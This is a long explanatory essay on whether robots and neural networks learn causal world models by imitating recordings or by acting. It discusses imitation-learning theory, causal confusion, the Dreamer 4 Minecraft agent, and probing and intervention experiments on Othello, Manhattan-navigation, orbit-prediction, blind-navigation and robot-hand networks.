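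Continuous movements are also harder to copy. A network can learn to choose exactly the same word or chess move as its teacher, but it will never exactly match the speed of a hand. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such small errors can grow exponentially for any learner that uses a simple, smooth policy, even if the physical system and the expert are both stable. If each step enlarges an error by 10%, for example, 0.1 mm becomes 12 mm after 50 steps and 1.4 metres after 100.

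The proof involves two physical systems that the learner can't tell apart from the recordings alone. The correct way to imitate the expert in either system would make the other unstable, so the learner is bound to get one of them wrong. A learner that knew how its actions affect the world could avoid this problem. A world model can therefore be useful to a robot even if its only aim is to copy.

This is a worst case, and the walking figure that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous movements. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grow less when the demonstrations cover a wider range of situations or the robot plans several movements at a time. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) that nearly all large robot policies now plan several movements at a time, and they found that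 part of the benefit comes from another kind of averaging. A network that predicts several movements ahead has in effect learned to predict each movement from several earlier moments, so it behaves like a group of policies whose errors partly cancel out.

### Flawed teachers and long tasks

To outdo its demonstrators by removing their random errors, a robot has to remove those errors over a whole task. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed this problem. In the paper, the teacher follows a good policy but, with probability $\eta$ at each step, does something else. The learner has to match the good policy without the errors.

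Suppose the teacher makes an error with probability $\eta=0.1$ at each step. The chance that a recording of $H$ steps contains no errors is then $0.9^H$, or about one in 200 for 50 steps and one in 38,000 for 100. If an error leads to situations from which the learner can learn nothing useful, only the error-free recordings show how the good policy finishes the task. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of recordings needed can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can act and ask the same flawed teacher for advice along the way, the number of attempts needed grows only as about the square of the length. The learner's own actions don't include the teacher's random errors, so it can reach the later stages and collect advice there.

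The chess networks learned from recordings of whole games and still surpassed their teachers, so the exponential growth isn't inevitable. Chess players who blunder usually play on, and their later moves are still informative. Pushing a cup near the edge of a table may be closer to the case where the growth is exponential.

### What copying can reach

A robot that copies its teachers can outperform them under certain conditions. The right action has to be the most common one in the data, or come mostly from the people who know best. The robot has to choose the most likely action or a sensible average, and stay in situations that the data covers. These conditions are easiest to meet in short tasks with many different demonstrators. Where they hold, robots will need less practice than Hinton and Sutton expect, but they will still need practice to remove mistakes that all the demonstrators make.

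A robot that only copies cannot gain information that is missing from its data. If recordings would look the same whether an opaque cup was full or empty, the robot can learn no more about the cup's weight from 100 demonstrators than from one. The model that connected a book with its author's birthplace could answer a question that no single expert could, but the experts' combined writing already contained the facts needed to answer it.

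These experiments provide little evidence about whether networks trained to copy form new concepts. Imitation training scores only a network's outputs, so it doesn't prevent the network from using unfamiliar representations internally. When Zhang and colleagues looked inside their chess network, they found that it grouped positions partly by which side was winning, a concept every chess player has.

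Foster and colleagues also describe an artificial task in which it takes many recordings to work out which of two possible experts the learner is copying. One situation would reveal the answer immediately, but neither expert ever enters it, so the recordings never include it, and nothing in DAgger leads the learner there. A learner that deliberately enters that situation can identify the expert in only a few attempts.

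## What acting reveals that watching does not

The recordings in Foster and colleagues' artificial task leave out the one situation that would settle the matter. Even recordings that cover every situation thousands of times can fall short, because they show which events go together but often not which causes which. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that a robot can learn things by acting that it couldn't learn by watching.

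### Same recordings, different causes

Suppose a robot studies recordings of an electric cup warmer with a lever on its side. In 100 moments picked at random, it finds the following:

| | Plate hot | Plate cold |
|---|---|---|
| Lever down | 40 | 10 |
| Lever up | 10 | 40 |

The lever could be a switch. People leave it down half the time, and because the plate heats and cools slowly, it is hot 80% of the time when the lever is down and 20% when it is up. The lever could also be a gauge. The plate is hot half the time for reasons unrelated to the lever, and its heat slowly bends a metal strip that pulls the lever down, so the lever is down 80% of the time when the plate is hot and 20% when it is cold. Both designs produce exactly this table, so more recordings would make the percentages more precise without showing which design is right.

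Now the robot pushes the lever down itself. Causal theorists write this as $do(\text{down})$, to distinguish it from merely seeing that the lever is down:

$$P(\text{hot}\mid \text{down})=0.8 \quad \text{for both designs}$$

$$P(\text{hot}\mid do(\text{down}))=0.8 \ \text{for a switch}, \quad 0.5 \ \text{for a gauge}$$

If the plate is hot after 16 of 20 separate pushes, that result is about 47 times as likely with a switch as with a gauge.

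A video would help rule out the lever as the cause if it showed the plate warming up before the lever moved. But timing can mislead when something off camera causes both events. If the owner always pushes the lever out of habit and then turns on the warmer at the wall, the plate warms up after the lever moves even though the lever does nothing.

Hidden causes can make a harmful action look helpful. In an example from *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021), 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would if nobody did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else, and physicians prescribe it mostly to people with a symptom that only resistant people have.

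Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish between knowing what we would see, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened if we had done something else. Their causal hierarchy theorem proves that for almost every causal system, even complete knowledge at one of these levels leaves questions at the next level open. A system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception, and there are no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of the same problem in sequences of situations and actions, the usual form of a robot's task.

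The theorem also limits what acting can reveal. In a population where half of patients would survive untreated, a trial would show the same survival rates for a treatment that makes no difference to anyone and one that saves half of all patients and kills the other half. Similarly, if a robot pushes a cup near the rim and the cup falls, further pushes can show how often a lower push works, but not always whether a lower push would have worked that time.

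With the right assumptions, a learner can use what it has observed to predict what an action will do. A robot that knows that levers on kitchen appliances are usually switches could reasonably guess what an unfamiliar lever does. It would have got that knowledge from people's experience or from its own experience with other machines.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Trained imitators make causal mistakes of this kind. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from video in which the dashboard is visible. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, reversing cause and effect.

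A minute of video at ten frames per second has 600 frames. If the driver brakes once for three seconds and the brake light lags by one frame, a network that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 598 frames, or 99.7% of them. It is wrong only in the frame when braking starts and the frame when it ends. When the network drives the car itself, however, the light is off at the start and comes on only after braking, so the network never brakes.

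de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to what an imitator could see in several control tasks and Atari games. The networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings left out of training. But those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In the game Pong, they predicted the expert better than the other networks and still scored lower.

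In an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, some networks received the car's recent path and others did not. Those that received it were better at predicting the demonstrator's actions in recordings left out of training, but they drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Small errors accumulate in any cloned policy, but here the extra information made the policy worse.

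Their remedy requires some acting. With two inputs, such as the pedestrian and the light, there are four possible sets of causes (either one, both or neither). They train a single network with randomly hidden inputs so that it can drive on any of these sets, then try different sets and favour those that earn more reward. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies based on different sets disagree most, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger. Trying the policy that ignores the light would quickly show that it brakes for pedestrians.

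Engineers who know which input is misleading may not need such trials. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses recordings alone to correct imitators that repeat their previous action. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that nobody has shown that a remedy for one form of the problem also works for another. It describes robot policies that associate actions with a camera angle and ignore the instruction. This problem remains unsolved, and researchers disagree about whether to call it causal confusion or a failure in unfamiliar situations.

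### Taking one's own actions as evidence

An imitator can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every box opened in recordings of this expert contains a prize. A network trained on those recordings can therefore open the wrong box and still predict that the prize is inside.

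The network then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in that box. Write $a$ for the chosen box and $\theta$ for the box with the prize. The two predictions are

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1$$

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

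The upper formula is correct for the expert, whose choice reveals where the prize is, but the lower one is correct for the network, because its choice reveals nothing about the prize. Ortega and colleagues call it self-delusion when a network treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. A system can learn about the world from the effects of its actions, such as finding a frog, but not from the actions themselves.

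A robot could make the same mistake with cups. Say half the cups are full, and a person who can feel their weight pushes hard on 90% of the full ones and 10% of the empty ones. A robot that copies this person but can't feel the weight pushes hard half the time. If it treats its own hard push as evidence, it becomes 90% sure that the cup is full when it should still be 50% sure, and its next action may then be wrong. Vedder describes a closely related problem in language models, which treat their own earlier statements as reliable.

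The problem disappears when the learner can see everything that influenced the expert's choice. If the boxes were transparent, seeing and doing would lead to the same prediction. When some influences are hidden, Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the system's own actions as interventions, which requires knowing which variables cause which. They also show that a network can learn to do this, but only if it is trained on what the expert would have done in the learner's place.

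### Learning to experiment from recordings

The causal hierarchy theorem is about data from passive observation, but recordings of people contain many interventions. If a video shows somebody pushing the warmer's lever at random times, a robot can learn from it whether the lever is a switch. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental results when someone else reads them. So a robot may not have to repeat experiments that people have already recorded.

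Another experiment tested whether an imitator could learn to experiment. Each task had five variables, A to E, with randomly chosen causal links. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed what changed, then used the results to make a given variable as large as possible. The imitator learned only by copying recordings of this program. In those recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly.

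The team then gave the imitator new systems in which D had the strongest effect on E, and let it act. It experimented, discovered the link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best ones more closely than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. In further tests, the imitator could not succeed by watching the new system without intervening.

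In another version, five of ten variables mattered in each task, and the imitator saw which five. It correctly experimented on combinations of variables that had never appeared together in training, without wasting steps on the other five.

The method also worked with images. An agent had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and could use a "magic wand" to change one feature of an object at a time. It learned more easily when it also had to predict written explanations of what each experiment had shown. Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. After four worked examples about two of the features, the model could identify the third as the cause in a new case if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

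Sutton argues that imitation is the wrong foundation because it contains no experience of consequences. These results count against the strong form of that claim, since an agent can learn by copying how to gather experience. But such an agent still had to perform the experiment to learn about a new system. The systems were also small, had no feedback loops, and allowed few possible experiments. A robot in a kitchen would have to decide for itself what to treat as a variable.

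### Practising inside recorded play

Dreamer 4 is a more demanding test of what an agent can learn from recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, with a record of every key press and mouse movement. It never played the real game during training. Its goal was to mine a diamond, which requires a long series of steps, such as collecting wood and making better and better tools. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

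The team first trained a world model to predict each image from earlier images and the player's actions. They then added a policy cloned from the players and a network that predicts rewards. Finally, the policy practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model, starting from recorded scenes. A penalty kept it fairly close to the cloned policy, which limited its freedom to find strategies unlike anything in the recordings.

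Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of 1,000 one-hour games and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. A policy cloned from the same recordings, starting from Google's pretrained vision and language model Gemma 3, made the pickaxe in 11% and never obtained a diamond. An earlier imitator, VPT, learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video but rarely got further than making sticks. Practice inside the world model made Dreamer 4 faster and more successful than its own cloned policy, especially at the harder steps.

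The agent therefore outperformed plain imitation of the same data, but it was still far worse than experienced players. It also gained no information that the recordings lacked. By practising inside a world model, an agent can work out what the recordings imply about strategies nobody tried, but it can't discover where the model is wrong. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version that learned to find diamonds by playing the game itself, without human data. It took up to 100 million steps, and every copy the team trained succeeded.

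Dreamer 4's world model had to separate what actions cause from what players usually do. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to play inside several world models. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, one of these models, whole structures appeared that the player had not built. Oasis had apparently learned that people who place a few blocks tend to place more. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's model and 5 inside the best version of Oasis. The part of Dreamer 4 that predicts the world isn't given the agent's task, so the task can affect its predictions only through the agent's actions.

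The team also tested how many recorded actions the world model needed. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it improved 85% as much on one measure of image accuracy as it did with actions for every hour, and just as much on another. With actions for ten hours, it improved 53% and 75% as much. When the recorded actions came only from the game's ordinary world, the model could still predict the effects of actions fairly well in two other worlds that it had seen only in video without recorded actions.

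This suggests that watching can supply most of a world model if a small amount of data shows what actions do. V-JEPA 2's 62 hours of robot recordings served a similar purpose. However, Minecraft is unusually favourable to this approach because the learner sees the same screen as the players did, and so nearly everything they based their choices on. A person handling a cup can also feel its weight and grip, which video doesn't record.

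### What a competent agent must know

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind asked what an agent must have learned if it performs well, rather than which data allow it to learn causes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), they proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

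The cup warmer shows how the proof works. Suppose a robot earns a point for correctly guessing whether the plate is hot. We tell it that somebody either cooled the plate with ice or pushed the lever down, and that the probability of ice is $m$. If the lever is a switch, the plate is hot with probability $0.8(1-m)$, so the robot should guess "hot" when $m$ is below 0.375 and "cold" when it is above. If the lever is a gauge, the probability is $0.5(1-m)$, so the robot should guess "cold" for any $m$ above zero. A robot that makes the best guess in all these cases must have information that the table of 100 moments doesn't contain, and we could work out from its guesses alone whether the lever is a switch or a gauge.

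The theorem requires the agent to cope with every such change to any variable that affects the result, and with every mixture of these changes. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, and that the environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions. If the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible by up to $\delta$, the recovered causal model is approximate. For small $\delta$, the model's error grows in proportion to $\delta$, and the model may omit weak causal links.

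Robots do alter their environment, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem for agents that pursue goals with up to $n$ steps. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate that we can recover from the agent's choices. If the agent's chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then

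$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, suppose a push moves a cup to the mark 80% of the time. If a robot achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on ten-step goals, its model's estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.20. With 100-step goals, the estimate is off by at most 0.06, or 0.08 if the robot achieves only half the best possible success rate. A robot can therefore fail often at long tasks and still need an accurate model to succeed as often as it does.

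We can recover the estimate by giving the agent a choice between two goals. For example, we might ask a robot to commit to reaching the mark in either at most seven of ten pushes or at least eight. A competent robot picks the more likely goal, so we can change the numbers until its choice switches and learn roughly how often its pushes reach the mark.

Rare events are an exception. If a push breaks the cup 1% of the time, then with $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$ the permitted error is 1.5 percentage points, larger than the probability of breakage. A robot could satisfy the theorem's conditions without having learned that the cup can break. The theorem also does not cover agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

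The theorem applies to environments that have a finite number of situations, all fully visible and reachable from one another, and rules that never change. Kitchens don't meet these conditions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also objects that real agents aren't equally good at everything, so it derives guarantees for the particular actions and situations in which an agent performs well. In small simulations, Richens and colleagues could still recover a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

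Both theorems hold however the agent was trained, so they give no reason to prefer experience over recordings. They show that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. However, Richens and Everitt note that no training method can produce such a robust agent if the training data don't determine the causal model. Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this means that a robot that copes with all these changes must have got its causal knowledge from its own actions, from recordings of people's actions, or from correct assumptions.

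### Kittens and children

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to give pairs of kittens the same visual experience while letting only one of each pair act. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes the experiment. The kittens were raised in the dark except for three hours a day in a lit carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements pulled the other around in a carrier. After eight weeks, Held and Hein tested both on a "visual cliff", an apparent drop with a shallow side and a deep side. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the kittens that had been carried showed no sign of it.

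A follow-up experiment made it less likely that the carried kittens were simply afraid to move. Each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while a machine carried it. It later passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other.

Held found similar effects in adults who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around learned to correct for the shift. People who rode in a wheelchair didn't, whether an experimenter pushed them or they controlled it themselves. Held concluded that people have to make the particular movement they are relearning.

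Other researchers had trouble repeating these results, and some found that people could adapt to distorted vision without moving at all. Bermejo and colleagues also describe a later study in which kittens had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars racing around a track. These kittens learned to see depth without walking, so the original carried kittens may simply not have been paying attention. But some kittens in the later study could start their cart by lifting their heads, and the others could still move their heads, so none were as passive as a camera.

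*Where Is the Action in Perception?* discusses another possibility, that the carried kittens saw the drop normally but hadn't learned to connect what they saw with how to move. They would then resemble a world model trained on video without actions, which might predict the next image well but not the effect of a particular movement. The experiments therefore suggest that acting helps an animal learn to control its body, but they don't show that acting is necessary for learning about the world.

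Children also learn causes by trying things out. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argue that language models are good at passing on what people already know, whereas children also discover new causes and new uses for objects. Kosoy and colleagues have compared ways of learning general causal rules, such as whether a machine needs one block or two together to switch on. According to Lampinen and colleagues, behavioural cloning did poorly in that work. An imitator that was told what reward to aim for did somewhat better, but only when the researchers forced it to explore. These comparisons involved systems from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models. Chinchilla's success with the three features also suggests that even then, an imitator could experiment sensibly if its examples showed someone doing so and explaining why.

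## World models found inside trained networks

Held and Hein could only observe their kittens' behavior, but researchers can change an artificial network's internal activity and run the network again. This tests whether the network uses the information that a probe can read from it. For example, researchers could give a robot an empty cup, change the activity in its network until the probe reads "full", and see whether the robot pushes the cup harder.

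Such experiments can test Sutton's claim that a network trained on text mimics people without modelling the world. Researchers have also run them on networks that learned by acting.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. The network never received the board, the rules or the colours of the discs.

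One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games between people. The top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version, 5.17% for the second and 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the team retrained the first version, leaving out every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings. Its error rate rose only to 0.02%.

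The team then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares for the network trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on championship games. This probe was a small neural network, so it might have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from Othello-GPT. But the same kind of probe misclassified about 25% of squares when the team applied it to an untrained network, so most of the computation must have happened in Othello-GPT.

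To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe's output changed for one disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 2.68 mismatches without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method also worked for boards that could never arise in a legal game.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation of the same board. They used a probe that only computes weighted sums to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The probe got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% when it classified discs by colour.

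Suppose part of the network's activity is +1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's. Because the players alternate, +1 means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed weighted sum of that value gives the colour. The probe can still identify the empty squares, which are about half of the total, so guessing the colour of the rest gives about 75% accuracy overall.

Adding a single set of numbers to the network's activity was enough to change which player it represented as owning a disc, and its predictions changed to match. The first team had missed this simple form because it labelled the discs as black or white rather than "mine" or "yours". Those are familiar ideas, and a concept that people don't have would be much easier to miss.

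The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves earlier in its computation than the correct board. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut could be enough to predict them. Altering the internal board still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it probably uses both the board and a shortcut.

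Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found representations of the board layout in seven language models that had learned Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. But Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that Othello networks with few layers can represent the board without using that representation.

Sutton's claim is therefore too strong as a general statement about prediction, because a network trained only to continue a record can learn to represent what produced the record and use that representation. However, the moves of an Othello game determine the board, so the network gained no information beyond what its data implied.

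### A map of Manhattan

A network's ability to make legal moves in a game is weak evidence that it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board.

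The team's main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the network learned to predict the next direction. The team generated three sets of routes and trained a separate network on each: shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and random walks.

Nearly all of the turns the networks predicted were legal, and the first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A further test compared pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection, with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network that tracks its position should accept the same ones after each. The random-walk network passed this test about half the time, and the other two passed it 10% and 5% of the time.

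Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. It included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors did not seem to explain the flaws in the network's map.

The same weakness appeared when the team forced detours. When they replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% of turns replaced, the share fell to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes about half the time with 75% of turns replaced.

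Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside these networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity whenever the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. The result, $u$, represents that intersection. They could then "teleport" the taxi by changing the activity $h$:

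$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_{\text{new}} - 1.5\,u_{\text{old}}$$

In each trial, both intersections were one move from the destination, but in different directions. After the change, the network chose the correct move for the new intersection in 93% of 200 trials. When randomly chosen intersections were used in place of the correct ones, it did so in 8%.

The team also inserted an intersection's representation into the network's activity, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. For 77% of streets, it was that of the correct next intersection. The network therefore represents where the taxi is and also where moves lead, which the Othello probes had not tested directly.

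The network's mistakes come largely from losing track of the current intersection. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so the signal for one partly activates similar ones. Suppose the true intersection has a signal of 10 and a similar one picks up 60% of that, or 6. Noise of 3 raises the wrong signal only to 9. If the true signal weakens to 5, the wrong one starts at 3, and the same noise raises it to 6. The wrong signal is now stronger, so the network mistakes one intersection for the other.

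The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test data. Many mix-ups were harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose from 63.1% to only 71.9%, so other weaknesses may also contribute to the failures.

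The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse:

| Routes in the training data | Intersections read reliably | Intersections where teleporting usually worked | Streets a probe could read | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest on altered maps | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion seems right for two of the three networks, the exception being the one trained on random walks. A random walk passes through the same intersection in many directions, while shortest routes show only the efficient ways through it. Recordings of skilled people may similarly leave a robot with a poor model of whatever those people avoid. The random-walk network may also have done better because it had 91 million routes to learn from, while the others had 2.9 million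 and 31 million.

The best network learned a fairly accurate map of Manhattan by copying random walks that a program had generated. Varied recordings were therefore enough, and the network did not have to explore the city itself.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

A network can also predict accurately without representing the law that a physicist would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new positions. The team then tested whether it had learned Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

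$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

They did this by briefly training the network further to predict forces, using the true forces as targets. If its internal model had been Newtonian, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the rest, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different law to the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When the team gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from its answers every time.

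This comparison may be somewhat unfair because the comparison model received the masses, and positions alone may not determine the force. A light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, but the force on the heavier planet is greater. The missing masses would not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, however.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board a random label, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and a network of the same design without that earlier training scored 0.71.

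This is compatible with the experiments on Othello-GPT because the two tests measured different things. Altering Othello-GPT's activity showed that it uses an internal board to predict moves, the task it was trained for. The later test measured whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. The networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, much as the taxi network represents intersections with the same legal moves similarly. Treating such boards alike is a reasonable shortcut for predicting moves, but it is a poor basis for other tasks.

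Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to its design. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so at first it treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions the network could see. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

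$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun, whose mass is $M$. A network given only two positions has to compute this pull, but one given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

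The probes suggested this. With two positions, a probe could read the force almost perfectly ($R^2$, the share of variation explained, was 0.999), but the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, the pattern reversed, with an $R^2$ of 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force.

The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits more accurately, so training it to predict better would not have pushed it toward Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Their evidence about what the networks represent comes only from probes, so the networks may not use the information the probes detect.

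### Finding the way without sight

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the most detailed evidence of world models in agents that learn by acting. The researchers trained agents to reach a given point, such as five metres north and two metres west, in simulated copies of real houses. The agents could sense only their own position and heading. They were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. No part of their design was meant to store a map.

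The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited. Their efficiency score was 62.9%, where 100% would mean always taking the shortest path. An agent with a depth camera scored 83%. A simple program that follows walls scored 46%, even though it was told which way to turn at each obstacle.

The agents followed walls too. They had no collision sensor, but a probe could detect whether they had just hit something from their memory with 98% accuracy. An agent can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position hardly changes.

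The agents also needed a long memory. Those without one almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. The agents therefore used information from much earlier in the journey, though that information may not have amounted to a map.

To test whether an agent's memory held a map of a house, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw the house's free space from the agent's final memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area marked free on both it and the true map by the area marked free on either one. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path. The maps were rough, though some correctly showed a corridor's far wall, which the agent had never touched.

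After one agent had reached its goal, the team transplanted its memory into a second agent, which then started the same journey. The second agent's efficiency score was 85.0%, and it took shortcuts through places the first agent had not crossed. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored about 13 points lower. The transplanted memory helped just as much on the journey back.

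The test shows that the first agent's memory contained enough about the layout of the house to guide action, which is stronger evidence than a rough drawing. It doesn't prove that the first agent used its memory as a map, because the second agent had learned to use such memories during its own training.

These agents had no human demonstrations. They learned about each new house by moving around in it, so their information did not come from imitating people, although anyone who lived there would have known the same facts. But learning by acting did not guarantee knowledge that generalized. An agent trained in a single house always succeeded there but never in a new one.

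The team found no conclusive evidence of similar maps in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that sight allows easier solutions, so an agent may build a map only if it needs one. A robot with good cameras might therefore navigate better than a blind agent but have a poorer internal map.

### A hand that predicts what it will feel

A robot that handles objects has to know how they will affect its hand, as well as where they are. In *Learning Awareness Models*, Amos, Dinh and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated robot hand with a box, a cylinder or an ellipsoid underneath it. The hand had no camera. A network learned to use earlier sensor readings and planned movements to predict the hand's 132 sensor readings, such as joint angles and fingertip pressures, up to 100 steps ahead.

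The training included no explicit information about the object, but the object's shape affected what the hand would sense. A probe could decode the shape from the network's activity even after the hand had let go. The network had to retain this information because the next grasp would depend on it.

The team tested whether these predictions could guide action by having a planner choose the movements predicted to produce the most fingertip pressure. The hand often squeezed the object, though sometimes it made a fist and pressed its fingers into its own palm. When the planner chose the movements whose results could be predicted with the most certainty, the hand kept away from the object. This is evidence that the network's predictions depended on the object, but a more direct test would be to change the network's representation of the object's shape and check whether the predicted sensations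 change too.

The team repeated part of the work with a physical hand and a foam wedge on a turntable. They trained a network on 1,093 recordings of two grasps each. A probe could read which way the wedge was facing from the network's activity.

In the simulation, one network learned from a fixed routine in which the hand closed and opened three times. Another learned from movements that the planner chose because the network's predictions of their results were most uncertain. When the hand was not touching the object, a probe could read the object's shape better from the second network.

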